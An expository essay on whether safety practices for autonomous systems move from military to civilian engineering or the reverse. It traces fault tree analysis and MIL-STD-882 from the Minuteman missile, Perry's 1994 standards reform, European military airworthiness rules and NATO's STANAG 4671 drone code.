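# How safety practices for autonomous systems move between the military and civilian sectors

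## What moves between the sectors, and how its direction can be told

Military and civilian engineers have both had to make autonomous systems safe, and safety practices have moved between the two sectors since the missile programmes of the early 1960s. These practices include ways of analysing hazards, written standards, limits on what a machine may do, and powers to enforce those limits. Researchers and officials disagree about the direction in which most of them move. The direction affects who writes the safety rules for military machines and who can enforce them.

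The Royal Air Force's Protector drone shows why the direction is hard to tell. An RAF programme director says its work includes "highly precise strike" in *GA-ASI Completes Qualification Testing for UK Protector Weapons*, an announcement from its American maker, General Atomics. On 29 April 2025 the UK's Military Aviation Authority certified that Protector is safe to fly without geographic restrictions, even over populous areas, according to General Atomics' *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2025). The authority judged the drone against *STANAG 4671*, an airworthiness code (a set of requirements for flying safely) that NATO had derived from CS-23, the European civil code for light aeroplanes. But General Atomics had developed the drone from an earlier military one, the MQ-9A Reaper, and the body that certified it was also military. Whether safety practice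 moved into defence here therefore depends on whether one considers the code, the aircraft or the certifying body.

### The terms and where they come from

Autonomy has no settled definition. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the innovation ecosystem driving the advance of autonomy in weapon systems*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines it as a technology's ability to carry out a task without human input, using software that interacts with its environment. An autonomous system is any machine or program with that ability. NATO makes a finer distinction in its drone code. The crew must start an automatic process, while an autonomous one needs no crew to start it or to step in. Protector, which a crew controls from the ground, has only modest autonomy by that test.

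Boulanin also points out that autonomy is a property that engineers can add to very different technologies, and that it has no market or academic discipline of its own. This makes it hard to trace. An autonomous system is therefore also likely to inherit its safety practices from the trade that built the underlying machine, such as aviation, car-making or missile work.

A safety practice is any technique, written standard, limit on use or means of enforcement that people adopt to keep a system from doing unintended harm. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in the system's safety. For Protector, by the company's own account, assurance came to more than 140,000 pages of technical data, supported by three test aircraft and fatigue tests equal to three airframe lifetimes. The whole effort took eleven years and cost over $500 million.

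Spin-off means movement from the military to the civilian sector, and spin-on means movement from the civilian to the military. Spin-off was once called "fallout". In the late 1950s, *Swords and Plowshares*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described the economic "fallout" from military research and gave the example of an influenza vaccine that came from an Army programme. NASA set up a Technology Utilization Program in 1962, after a mandate from Congress, and in its own history it calls the commercial results spinoff products. Because NASA is a civilian agency, it was using the word for movement from government to the market, and the word still has this looser sense.

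The term "spin-on" entered the discussion later. In *Dual-Use Technologies*, a lecture to the Engineering Academy of Japan, Lewis Branscomb (1990) defined a spin-off as a military product that finds a civil use and a spin-on as a civil product put to military use. He used both terms only for finished goods. He spoke of technology transfer when tools and manufacturing processes crossed between sectors, sharing when one team of engineers served both markets, and diffusion when public science spread. He considered finished goods among the weakest links between the sectors. In aerospace, he thought design tools and methods of testing and modelling mattered more than airframes.

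Safety practices belong with the tools and methods, so describing them as "spin-off" or "spin-on" stretches Branscomb's terms. American law gives some support for this broader use. Congress's 1992 definition of "dual use" included standards, processes and acquisition practices as well as products (Bailey, 1993, *Dual Use Technology*).

Branscomb also argued that the direction of transfer changes as a technology ages. Military buyers drove early microelectronics, when volumes were small and costs high. Once the technology matured, the US government made up less than a tenth of the market, and the armed forces got most of what they needed from civilian industry.

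By then the term "spin-off" had begun to look naive. Branscomb, Carter and colleagues (1992), in *Beyond Spinoff*, preferred "dual-use technology", meaning technology with both military and commercial applications. Bailey, a US Air Force colonel, explained that officials had treated spin-off as free and more or less spontaneous, although historically little had moved without substantial human involvement. *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996), written for the US Department of Defense's research agency, noted that the literature on spin-on had built up more recently than the literature on spin-off.

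Japan was often used as an example. In *Rich Nation, Strong Army* (1994), Richard Samuels traced how the country's post-war planners reversed an older order of priorities and put commercial technology first, so that advances spread through industries such as aerospace that serve both sectors. The general balance later seems to have shifted the same way. According to *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), spin-ons had become more important than spin-offs.

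### Four things that can move separately

Most of that literature concerns technology, but other things also move between the sectors. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms for soldiers and rescue workers, Longo (2026) finds that data, algorithms and categories move between civil and military uses. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026) adds shared methods, personnel, infrastructures and evaluation practices as channels for AI. For safety, it is necessary to distinguish four things, because any of them can move without the others.

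- Techniques are ways of finding or containing hazards. In run-time assurance, for instance, a simple and trusted monitor takes over from a complex controller when a safety limit is near. Techniques travel in textbooks and in people's heads, and engineers seldom need anyone's permission to use them.
- Written standards set down what a system must satisfy. Any organisation can copy the text and strike out what does not fit, as NATO did with CS-23.
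- Limits on use restrict the tasks or places for which people may employ a system. A supplier's usage policy, which lists forbidden uses of its AI model, is one. Such limits can change character on the way. Longo describes how a principle like meaningful human control turns into audit trails, checklists and formal sign-offs, which may support human judgement or may only demonstrate control on paper.
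- Means of enforcement are powers to refuse, withdraw or punish. They rest on law or contract, and that ties them to a place. The convention on international civil aviation does not require military aircraft to meet civil airworthiness rules, a point that opens NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2019). NATO followed the civilian text anyway and left certification to national authorities on the military side. The standard crossed; the civilian regulator's power did not.

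A technology can therefore move one way between the sectors while its safety practice moves the other, because the two take shape at different stages. Boulanin argues that in basic and applied research, a project often can't be identified as civil or military. The two diverge during development, when the end user's requirements are introduced. Safety requirements are introduced at about the same point, and they depend on where the system will operate and who must give permission. General Atomics started from a military airframe, but its customers wanted to fly in civil airspace, among airliners and over towns, so they needed a kind of evidence already recognised in aviation.

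The opposite pairing, a civilian design built to military requirements, also occurs. Branscomb described the MILVAX, a military computer from the American contractor Raytheon. Its architecture was identical to that of a new commercial machine from Digital Equipment Corporation, but Raytheon built it in hardware that met military specifications. Those specifications had more to do with ruggedness than with safety, but in both cases the user who bears the consequences of a failure sets the requirements. A specially developed military computer might ordinarily have cost ten times as much as the commercial machine. The MILVAX cost only about 30 percent more, but it still did not sell well.

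### Evidence for direction

The clearest evidence of a standard's origin is a citation of its source. NATO identifies CS-23 as the basis for its drone code, and Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority confirms this. But the citation identifies only the immediate source. It doesn't show where the civilian drafters of CS-23 got their own ideas, some of which may have been military. It also doesn't show how much the borrowers had to change. The Australian authority accepts the NATO code only with further requirements of its own, and for light drones NATO (2014) concluded that it could not derive a suitable code from existing civil or military rules for crewed aircraft, and wrote a hybrid. Shared text is also weak evidence of shared practice, since two organisations can act differently on the same paragraph.

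People who change sectors take undocumented knowledge with them. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) notes that the Pentagon has hired executives from commercial AI companies, who presumably bring some of what they know about testing and releasing models. This kind of transfer is difficult to measure. *Measuring Spillover Effects from Defense to Civilian Sectors* (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2020) used 513 LinkedIn profiles to track the jobs, from 2009 to 2019, of people who worked or had worked for three large German arms companies. Half of them, 257 people, had worked only for defence-oriented companies in that time. This group also changed jobs less often, 3.24 times on average, compared with 4.61 for people who had held mostly civilian posts.

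Riebe and colleagues interpret the result as support for the idea that little knowledge spills over from German defence into civilian industry. However, they could not measure how much knowledge people took with them when they changed jobs, and they left the direction of the moves to future work. Their sample began with arms companies, so the finding that half stayed in defence cannot be generalised to all engineers. Job titles also do not show whether the people who moved knew anything about safety, and one experienced hazard analyst might matter more to a civilian firm than many sales staff.

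Patent citations allow larger counts. When one patent cites another, researchers infer that knowledge passed between them. The results conflict. Jon Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, found no difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies spread, while Stefka Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022), in *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, found no citations between European AI and weapons patents. Both kinds of count miss patents that states keep secret and the large amount of know-how that is never patented. They also include citations made for reasons other than borrowing, such as a patent's historical importance. The method is even weaker for safety practices, because nobody patents an airworthiness code or a ban on a particular use, so these could move between sectors without producing any citations.

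Contract terms record what a buyer demanded, and they are the most direct evidence about enforcement. A military standard, a technical or process requirement that a defence ministry issues, binds a supplier when a contract cites it. Changes in buying rules can also signal a change in the direction of movement. Bailey writes that American defence buyers long had to consider equipment built to military specifications first and commercial products last; the 1992 act required them to look at commercial technology first. White and colleagues write that military standards can make a manufacturing process unique to defence and so separate it from commercial production. A contract clause may therefore stop a practice from moving between the sectors.

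Contracts do not show how organisations behave. Branscomb observed that the Pentagon was urging its services to buy commercial goods but that they were very slow to do so. A clause can also cite a standard without indicating who first worked out its contents. Still, a named source or a contract clause is better evidence about safety practices than a count of patents or careers, because it concerns the practice itself rather than the technology or person that might have carried it.

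### Five views of the direction

There are five competing views on which way safety practices move between the sectors. They also differ on whether a practice keeps its force when it moves and who can then enforce it. Some writers hold that the practices began in defence, and that civilian engineers adopted methods military engineers had developed for missiles. Others hold that civilian rules were shaping defence practice well before the present generation of AI, with aviation as the main example. A third group argues that practices move in both directions, citing systems such as aircraft collision avoidance and driverless vehicles. Sceptics argue that little moves between the sectors, because secrecy, separate careers and different laws keep them apart. According to the newest view, the main source is now the commercial laboratories that build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose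 models of their time, and their safety methods and usage policies enter the armed forces together with the models.

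## The view that defence is the source: from missile safety to civilian engineering

The best evidence for the first of the five views, that safety practices began in defence, comes from the American ballistic missile programmes of the early 1960s. Those programmes led to two things engineers still use, fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to its possible causes, and *MIL-STD-882*, the US military standard for system safety. The documentary evidence linking fault trees to civilian industry is much stronger than the evidence linking the standard to it.

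### Why missiles needed a new discipline

Aircraft designers traditionally learned from crashes. Investigators found the cause, and the makers corrected it in the aircraft already flying and in the next model. Designers of nuclear missiles could not learn this way. A missile stood ready for years with nobody aboard to correct a fault, and a single mistaken launch could start a war. Early missiles also endangered their crews. Between June 1963 and May 1964, four Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos in New Mexico and Oklahoma during fuelling exercises.

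The Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that the US Air Force kept in underground silos, made accidental launch an urgent concern. The papers of the Fletcher Committee (2016), released in redacted form decades later, include terms of reference, dated 26 July 1961, for a study group on the missile's flexibility and safety. Within three weeks the programme's managers had sent Boeing a directive on protection against unauthorised launch. A preliminary study of protection against inadvertent launch followed on 31 August.

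Engineers could not answer the question by checking one component at a time. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* (1963), which covers a later version of the Minuteman system, lists seven companies that had to contribute analyses of their own equipment. An accidental launch might need a fault in one company's equipment to coincide with a fault in another's, and the final launch sequence was irreversible once it had begun.

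In system safety, the discipline that grew up around such problems, engineers look for hazards in a whole system during design and remove or reduce them. Reliability engineers, by contrast, check whether parts keep working. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a booklet for managers and designers, explains the difference with a leak in an aircraft's fuel line. A reliability analyst would normally ask only whether the leak makes the engine run outside its limits. A safety analyst must also consider fire, uneven thrust, lost range, the equipment the engine drives, and what the aircraft was doing when the power dropped.

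### How a fault tree works

Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, studied Minuteman's launch control system in a report dated 15 September 1962. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ericson, 2000), a set of training slides, credits fault tree analysis to H. Watson of Bell Laboratories, working with A. Mearns, and dates it to about 1961. Boeing reprinted the Bell engineers' explanation of their reasoning in its Minuteman plan.

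They began with a domestic hot-water tank. The analyst writes the event to be prevented, the tank bursting, at the top of a diagram and the events that could directly cause it underneath. The analyst then adds the causes of each of those events, and continues down until reaching parts with measured failure rates. Two main symbols join the levels: an AND gate, which means that all the events beneath it must exist together, and an OR gate, which means that any one of them is enough.

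The tank bursts only if the relief valve fails to open (A) while the burner keeps heating the water. The burner stays on if the temperature sensor fails to signal the controller (B), if the controller fails to operate the gas valve (C), or if the gas valve fails to close (D). In Boolean algebra, where a plus sign stands for OR and multiplication for AND, the burst F is:

F = A × (B + C + D)

Multiplying this out gives three combinations: AB, AC and AD. Analysts call each one a minimal cut set, meaning a group of failures that is just enough to cause the top event. All three contain A, so the relief valve deserves the most attention. If a cut set had only one member, a single failure could burst the tank. A designer can use the tree to find such weak points before anyone estimates how likely each failure is.

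To get a probability, the analyst multiplies at an AND gate, provided the failures are independent, and adds at an OR gate, provided they are rare. Suppose a machine has two safeguards, each of which fails with probability 1 in 1,000, and an accident happens only when both fail. If they fail independently, the chance of an accident is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. Now suppose both depend on one power supply, which fails with probability 1 in 100,000 and disables them together. An accident can now happen in two ways, so the analyst adds them:

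0.00001 + (0.001 × 0.001) = 0.000011

That is about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the earlier figure. Nearly all of it comes from the power supply. Making one of the safeguards ten times better would lower the total only to about 1.01 in 100,000.

An analyst might include the power supply in the tree but still get the wrong answer by listing its failure under each safeguard separately and then multiplying the two totals. The result, 0.00101 × 0.00101, is still about 1 in a million, as if the shared supply made almost no difference. Boeing's plan includes a general proof that when branches that share a failure meet at an AND gate, multiplying them directly gives a probability that is too low, which understates the danger. The remedy is to simplify the algebra before calculating the probability. If X and Y are the separate failures of the safeguards and S is the failure of the supply, (X + S)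 × (Y + S) reduces to S + XY, which is the correct sum above.

Time also matters, because two faults can combine only if the first is still present when the second occurs. Boeing gives the rate at which two faults coincide as roughly λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are their failure rates and τ₁ and τ₂ are how long each lasts before it is repaired. Boeing's analysts assumed that a fault found and repaired in normal maintenance lasted 48 hours. If each fault stayed hidden for a year instead, the rate would be about 180 times higher. This is why the Bell engineers drew a separate tree for the system that reported faults to the launch crew. A failed warning light could not launch a missile, but it could leave another fault unnoticed for a long time.

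The fault tree for Minuteman also showed a conflict between safety and readiness. The Air Force had added a "launch enable system", partly to guard against inadvertent launch. Its designers made it fail in the armed position, because an enemy might otherwise have disabled a squadron by damaging it. Many single faults could therefore arm the safety switch, so that branch of the tree consisted mostly of OR gates. Arming the switch removed one of the barriers to a launch but did not by itself launch a missile.

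The Bell engineers warned that people tend to trust calculated probabilities once they have them, "forgetting their shaky foundations". Boeing's analysts assumed that failures occurred at random and that people had connected and operated the system properly. They also left human intervention out of their definition of a fault. A fault tree built on these assumptions can miss an accident in which every part does what its designers intended but they intended the wrong thing. This limitation matters more for software, which can do harm while running exactly as written.

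### From Minuteman to airliners and reactors

The Air Force made fault tree analysis compulsory on Minuteman. According to Boeing's plan, the contract required fault trees to determine the probabilities of an inadvertent launch and of an authorised launch that went wrong and sent an armed warhead outside the permitted area. The other contractors sent their trees to Boeing, which had to combine them, and the contractors' engineers met every month. According to Ericson, David Haasl of Boeing had recognised the method's value for safety in 1963, and the company applied it to the entire missile from 1964. Engineers presented the first technical papers on it at a conference in Seattle in June 1965.

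Ericson dates Boeing's first use of fault trees on commercial aircraft to about 1966, and Boeing's documents support this. *Fault Tree for Safety* replaced a January 1966 booklet of the same title, and Boeing intended it for both military and commercial aircraft. It credits Bell Laboratories with the idea and Minuteman with the first successful use, and reports that Boeing had since used the technique on its planned supersonic transport and other recent airliner programmes. This is strong evidence that the method passed from missiles to airliners, because Boeing recorded its origin soon after making the move.

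Boeing's engineers had to adapt fault tree analysis for aircraft. A missile in a silo stays in one state most of the time, whereas an aircraft taxis, climbs, cruises and lands, and its engines are more likely to fail at full power than at idle. The engineers added a gate for conditions that hold only some of the time, such as a sideways swing too strong for the pilot to correct, and used flight simulators to estimate how often crews would respond correctly. Large trees also took too long to calculate. Boeing estimated that a tree with 300 gates and a top event (the failure being analysed) with a probability of 1 in 100,000 needed about 275 hours of computer time. Importance sampling, a statistical technique that simulates rare failures more often than they would occur and then corrects the result, cut this to 17 minutes.

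The booklet works through an example, the loss of steering during take-off in an imaginary large aircraft. The first simulation estimated about 12 cases in 100 million flight hours and identified the parts most responsible, including jammed valves and loose objects near the rudder pedals. After five changes to the design, the estimate fell to about 4. The failure data came from Air Force and Navy maintenance records and from Boeing's own files, which together covered several military aircraft and nearly every airline outside the communist countries. By this stage, a method that had begun in a missile programme was using data from civilian flights.

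The nuclear industry took up fault tree analysis in the 1970s. Ericson writes that power engineers improved the computer codes, and that the method then spread abroad mainly through nuclear power. William Vesely developed the theory for calculating how a system's failure probability changes over time at Idaho Nuclear Corporation, which ran reactor research for the US government. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, a tutorial from the University of Nottingham, dates this theory to almost ten years after Watson's work. The Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, used fault trees to estimate the chance of serious reactor accidents. The four authors of the commission's 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook* included Vesely and also Haasl, who had championed the method on Minuteman.

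According to Ericson, the chemical industry adopted fault tree analysis in the 1980s, and robotics and software followed in the 1990s. These dates are a practitioner's outline, unsupported by the kind of documents that exist for aircraft. According to *Fault Tree Analysis*, a reference page from the engineering society IEEE, the international civilian standard *IEC 61025* now sets out the method, and many safety frameworks require it, including some for aviation software and nuclear instruments.

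### The military standard for system safety

*MIL-STD-882* also came out of missile work. In 1962 the Air Force division responsible for ballistic missiles wrote system safety requirements for its contractors. The Air Force turned these into a more general specification in 1963, and the Department of Defense issued *MIL-STD-882* in July 1969. The second edition, *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), required the department's agencies to put a system safety programme into every applicable contract. If an agency required a detailed safety plan, the contractor submitted it with its bid, and the plan became part of the contract once approved.

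The current edition is *MIL-STD-882E*, issued in May 2012 and amended by Change 1 on 27 September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The 2012 text, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), restored detailed task descriptions at the request of government and industry. An earlier edition had dropped them after the 1994 reform of military standards.

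The standard ranks remedies for a hazard from most to least effective:

1. Remove the hazard altogether by choosing a different design or material.
2. Alter the design so that an accident is less severe or less likely.
3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt the accident.
4. Provide devices that warn people.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Remedies lower on the list depend more on someone noticing a danger and reacting correctly. For the two worst classes of accident, engineers should avoid relying on the fifth remedy alone. The ranking is older than the 2012 text. The contents list of the 1993 edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, has four steps in the same order, from design for minimum risk to procedures and training.

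To decide how much a hazard matters, engineers combine the severity of the worst likely accident with its probability. A catastrophic accident is one that could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. An improbable one generally has a chance below one in a million. The matrix turns each combination into a level of risk:

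| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the standard, a hazard that could kill someone is rated at least medium risk, however unlikely it is, unless the designers eliminate it. The standard expressly excludes training and warnings as ways of eliminating a hazard.

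Some risk nearly always remains. The manufacturer supplies the evidence, but a named authority has to accept the risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. The standard leaves the choice of authority to a separate Pentagon instruction on buying equipment. The 2008 version of that instruction reserved high risks for a service's most senior acquisition official and let programme managers accept medium and low ones. For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's users, of equivalent rank to the official accepting the risk, must also formally agree.

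The 2012 edition also covers autonomy, so a missile-era standard is now part of the rules for autonomous weapons and vehicles. Engineers classify each software function by how much control it has over the hardware, up to full autonomy. They combine this with the severity of the accident the function could cause to determine how much analysis and testing it needs.

The lineage from the standard into civilian practice is harder to document. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian regulator, has the 1977 edition in its files, but this doesn't prove that it adopted anything from it. SET's *System Safety Program* (2011), a draft internal standard, does show use, because it includes a chart that converts the military risk matrix into a more conventional five-by-five grid, but SET is only one company. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Handbook* (2000) is better evidence,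 because it comes from a civilian regulator and cites *MIL-STD-882* by name.

*IEC 61508*, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, shows that resemblance is limited evidence of where a practice came from. Its guidance includes a sample risk table with the same four severity labels and five main probability levels as the military matrix. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the labels could have come through an intermediate standard. The table is also only an illustration, and the standard's main requirements take a different form.

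Some recent proposals would bring civilian standards into defence. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) finds that the military standard gives a general method but little detail on which remedies suit which level of risk. The paper proposes using *ISO 26262*, the civilian standard for electronic systems in cars, to help contractors comply. The Pentagon has considered going further. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a defence industry conference presentation, DeLuca and Vega (2024) describe a working group that had found 62 gaps in the standard and could recommend revising it, replacing parts of it with references to civilian standards, or cancelling it in favour of a civilian one.

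### Whether military need did the work

The Air Force paid for fault tree analysis, but employees of private companies invented and developed it. Bell Laboratories belonged to a telephone company, and the launch control system it studied was largely a network for transmitting and decoding signals. The Bell engineers traced their algebra to George Boole's *Laws of Thought* of 1854 and noted its connection with switching. Telephone engineers already knew this algebra well, so part of the method probably entered defence from civilian engineering before returning to civilian use as a safety technique.

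Other basic methods started outside defence. In the 1960s the British chemical company ICI developed hazard and operability studies, in which a team reviews a plant's design and asks what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure departed from its intended value. The Reactor Safety Study established the event tree, which traces a first failure forwards to its possible outcomes. Chauncey Starr's risk thresholds, proposed in the same year as the first *MIL-STD-882*, also came from civilian work. The missile programmes were therefore one important source among several for modern safety engineering.

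More of the work on fault trees had public funding than had a military purpose. Boeing's supersonic transport was a civilian aircraft, but the federal government paid for most of its development until Congress ended the funding in 1971. Vesely's reactor work was also government research. A defender of the first view could fairly reply that the Air Force, besides paying, demanded a probability for an event that had never happened and could make seven companies hand over the analyses needed to calculate it. Without that demand, the Bell engineers' idea might have stayed in a single report.

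But such a demand can also arise outside the armed forces. Reactor engineers also could not rely on learning from accidents, which were too rare and too serious for that, and this probably explains their interest in fault trees better than any military effort to spread them. If so, civilian industry might well have developed something similar on its own, though perhaps some years later.

The move into aviation also depended on Boeing, which was unusual in making both Minuteman missiles and airliners. The method could therefore pass from one group of Boeing's engineers to another without a licence, a sale or a change of employer. The method still needed new gates, data and software, which fits Bailey's point that little moved between the sectors without substantial human involvement.

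Boeing's engineers could use the same kind of fault tree for an airliner as for the Minuteman missile, but the Federal Aviation Administration, not the Air Force, decided whether the airliner was safe enough to carry passengers. On Minuteman, Boeing submitted its final analysis to the Air Force, and under *MIL-STD-882* a defence official accepts any remaining risk.

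## The view that civilian rules were already the source before frontier AI

Armed forces were deliberately adopting civilian rules long before they bought frontier AI. In the United States, Defense Secretary William Perry issued the best-known order to do so on 29 June 1994. Congress had told defence buyers two years earlier to consider commercial technology first, and Perry applied the same preference to the rules for designing, making and testing equipment. In Europe, military authorities later rebuilt much of their airworthiness system on the civil model. Both cases suggest that the military has been borrowing civilian safety rules for decades, although the evidence from aviation is much stronger than that from Perry's reform.

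### Perry's memorandum

In the 1994 Department of Defense memorandum *Specifications & Standards*, Perry told buyers to start with a performance specification, which describes what the equipment must do and leaves the design to the supplier. If that was impracticable, they had to use a non-government standard, usually from an engineering society or trade association. They could use military specifications and standards only as a last resort and with a waiver from the official responsible for approving the programme.

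Other parts of the memorandum affected enforcement more directly. A defence contract might cite a specification that cited others, and so on. Perry made the documents cited in the contract binding, along with any they cited directly, and reduced the rest to guidance. He also told the services to cut direct government oversight by replacing much of their own testing and inspection with process controls (checks on how a factory works) and non-government standards.

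Perry made an exception for naval nuclear propulsion, where the programme's director kept a statutory power to choose the specifications. The reform therefore did not cover one of the Navy's most dangerous technologies. Perry's reasons for the general change were lower costs, access to commercial technology and a shared industrial base, and he did not mention safety.

Little of this was new. Congress's auditors at the GAO reported in *Acquisition Reform* (1994) that the Pentagon had been trying to rely less on military specifications for over 20 years, with only modest success. Of the 24 recommendations behind Perry's programme, 17 resembled ones in earlier reports. The auditors thought this attempt went further because it came with a detailed plan, but the team behind the plan could not support its estimate that the work would cost $388 million.

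By November 1994 the Department of Defense had adopted more than 1,200 commercial standards, its largest single batch. For software, it approved a new military standard, *MIL-STD-498*, but promised to cancel it once a commercial equivalent appeared. The Air Force also cut the number of military documents in individual contracts, from 200 to 5 in its contract for overhauling C-130 transport aircraft and from 110 to 43 in its contract for Milstar communications satellites.

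Those figures come from McNally (1997), *Will Commercial Specifications Meet Our Future Air Power Needs?*, which supported Perry's aims but criticised the services for being "overzealous" in carrying them out. McNally, an Air Force officer who had taught defence buyers, wrote that a preference for avoiding military standards had become almost a ban. In the Army, the unwritten rule was that a programme manager who wanted approval should not ask for a military standard. Some managers copied the text of a standard into the contract without naming the standard, or listed it "for guidance only", which left suppliers unsure what they had to do.

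McNally was also concerned that officials were cancelling standards before anyone had written replacements. The American aerospace industry's trade association complained that some of the cancelled documents defined as many as a third of the parts in most aircraft. A buyer who gives up military testing also needs the supplier's test data, and Perry's memorandum did not require anyone to publish it. One government organisation tested commercial power converters and planned to publish the results online, but dropped the plan under threat of a lawsuit.

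The Pentagon later accepted part of this criticism. In the Defense Standardization Program Journal's *Non-Government Standards* (2015), Gregory Saunders, the head of its standards office, wrote that many commercial standards had not been designed for defence contracts and that contractors had applied them inconsistently. The commercial standard for configuration management, which means tracking the exact version of every part and document, stated in its foreword that it was not written as a set of requirements. No commercial standard covered manufacturing management, so contracts generally left the subject out. One industry leader told the Pentagon that in the 1990s he had laid off all his producibility engineers, who check that a design can be manufactured reliably, because they seemed to add cost.

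In 2011 the Pentagon let the military services argue for bringing back some of the cancelled standards, but it still turned to civilian publishers to fill the gaps. SAE International, an engineering society, approved a new manufacturing standard, *AS6500*, in November 2014. A committee of experts from the Pentagon and the defence industry wrote it, and in many ways it replaced a cancelled military standard. *AS6500* is therefore better described as defence practice with a civilian publisher than as spin-on.

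Perry's reform is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted civilian rules, but weaker evidence that civilian safety practice moved into defence. Most of the documents concerned parts, manufacturing and paperwork, which affect safety only indirectly. The main safety standard, *MIL-STD-882*, survived the reform.

### European military airworthiness rules

In aviation, militaries adopted both the text of the civilian rules and the procedure for applying them. A civil aviation authority approves an aircraft design once, by issuing a type certificate. It first sets the certification basis: the paragraphs of the airworthiness code that apply to the design, plus special conditions for any feature the code's drafters did not foresee. The manufacturer must then show, by calculation or by ground and flight tests, that the design meets each item. The authority publishes acceptable ways of showing this,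 and the manufacturer may propose others.

Once satisfied, the authority issues the certificate for the design, and each aircraft built to that design needs a separate certificate of airworthiness. The manufacturer must report dangerous defects for as long as the type flies, and the authority can order every operator to correct them.

European armed forces used to have their own national airworthiness rules. *Harmonising airworthiness* (2015), an article in AEROSPACE by Air Vice-Marshal Martin Clark of the UK's Military Aviation Authority, traces the British military design code to a handbook of strength calculations from February 1918. These national differences became expensive when several countries bought the same aircraft. On 10 November 2008, the 26 states taking part in the European Defence Agency, an EU body, agreed to set up a forum to harmonise their rules.

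The forum took its model from the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's civil regulator. Clark describes the aim as rules "as military as necessary but as civil as practicable". The European Military Airworthiness Requirements, or EMARs, keep the civil numbering. *EMAR 21* covers the certification of designs, like the civil Part 21, and *EMAR 145* covers maintenance organisations, like the civil Part 145. The European Defence Agency, which sponsored the project, forecast savings of about 10 percent in the development of multinational aircraft and up to half of the programme time, but Clark offers no measured results.

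Some of the framework had a military source. The forum also produced a handbook to help nations choose detailed design criteria, initially basing it on an American military handbook, *MIL-HDBK-516*. The forum's handbook lists civil and military requirements side by side.

The European Defence Agency's *EMAR 21* (2025), the current text of the certification rules, closely follows the civil version. The forum approved this third edition on 27 May 2025. It opens with a list of the EU civil regulations that its drafters reviewed, and the revision history ties nearly every edition to a change in civil law. The military text lags the civil rules by some years. The EU replaced its main civil regulation in August 2012, but the military text did not reflect the new one until October 2016. The 2025 edition adds civil amendments from December 2020 and April 2021 on matters such as maintenance instructions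 and ageing aircraft.

The drafters added some paragraphs for military use that have no civil equivalent, and put the letter M in their numbers. These include a paragraph on integration and a group on how an authority investigates, approves and monitors the organisations that design aircraft. Much of the rest also appears in civil aviation rules. For example, a certificate holder must report a possible unsafe condition within 72 hours of identifying it, and the authority must issue a directive if the same danger is likely to exist in other aircraft.

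*EMAR 21* keeps the civil procedure almost intact, and its most important change is to the definitions. Throughout, "certificate" means a military certificate and "authority" means a national military airworthiness authority. A manufacturer can get credit for a civil certificate it already holds, but EASA makes none of the decisions. There is no central military regulator either, which Clark says would have been "wholly inappropriate" because of national sovereignty. Each country chooses whether to adopt the requirements in full or in part in its own rules, and its defence ministry keeps the power to enforce them.

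### NATO's codes for drones

The technical requirements for certifying larger military drones such as Protector are in *STANAG 4671*, an airworthiness code that NATO adapted from CS-23, the civil code for light aeroplanes. The NATO code covers fixed-wing drones weighing 150 to 20,000 kg that regularly fly in airspace shared with other traffic. The drafters kept the civil paragraph numbers, so an engineer can compare the two texts line by line. Where a civil paragraph made no sense for a drone, they kept its number and wrote "not applicable". They also added two parts, on the radio link and the ground control station.

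NATO also had to change what counts as a catastrophe for drones. Codes for crewed aircraft treat any crash as catastrophic because it will probably kill the people on board. NATO's drone rules count only the danger to people on the ground, including the drone's own crew. They class an uncontrolled crash that could kill someone as catastrophic, and a controlled descent into empty land that destroys the drone as "hazardous", the next class down.

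NATO then limits how often such failures may happen. The rarest class in the code covers failures that occur less than once in a million flight hours. If current technology cannot meet the targets for individual failures, the manufacturer may instead show that all catastrophic failures together occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. At that rate, a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year would have one about every ten years. For airliners, civil authorities expect any single catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. NATO started from the code for light aeroplanes, which is one of civil aviation's more lenient standards.

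NATO recommends using *ARP 4761*, a civil guide to aircraft safety assessment, to show that a design meets the targets. Fault trees are one of the guide's main tools. NATO accepts the tasks in *MIL-STD-882* as an alternative. Fault tree analysis had thus passed from the Minuteman missile into civil aviation, then back into a military code through a civilian document.

The code leaves out much of what is specific to military drones, including the release of weapons and deliberate interference with the radio link. It also does not cover the means of avoiding other aircraft. A drone with a special military mode, such as arming its weapons, can still get a certificate if the manufacturer keeps that mode, when inactive, well separated from the basic aircraft. NATO also excludes "non-deterministic flight", in which the crew cannot predict what the drone will do. The civil model therefore gives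 military certifiers the least help with the most autonomous drones.

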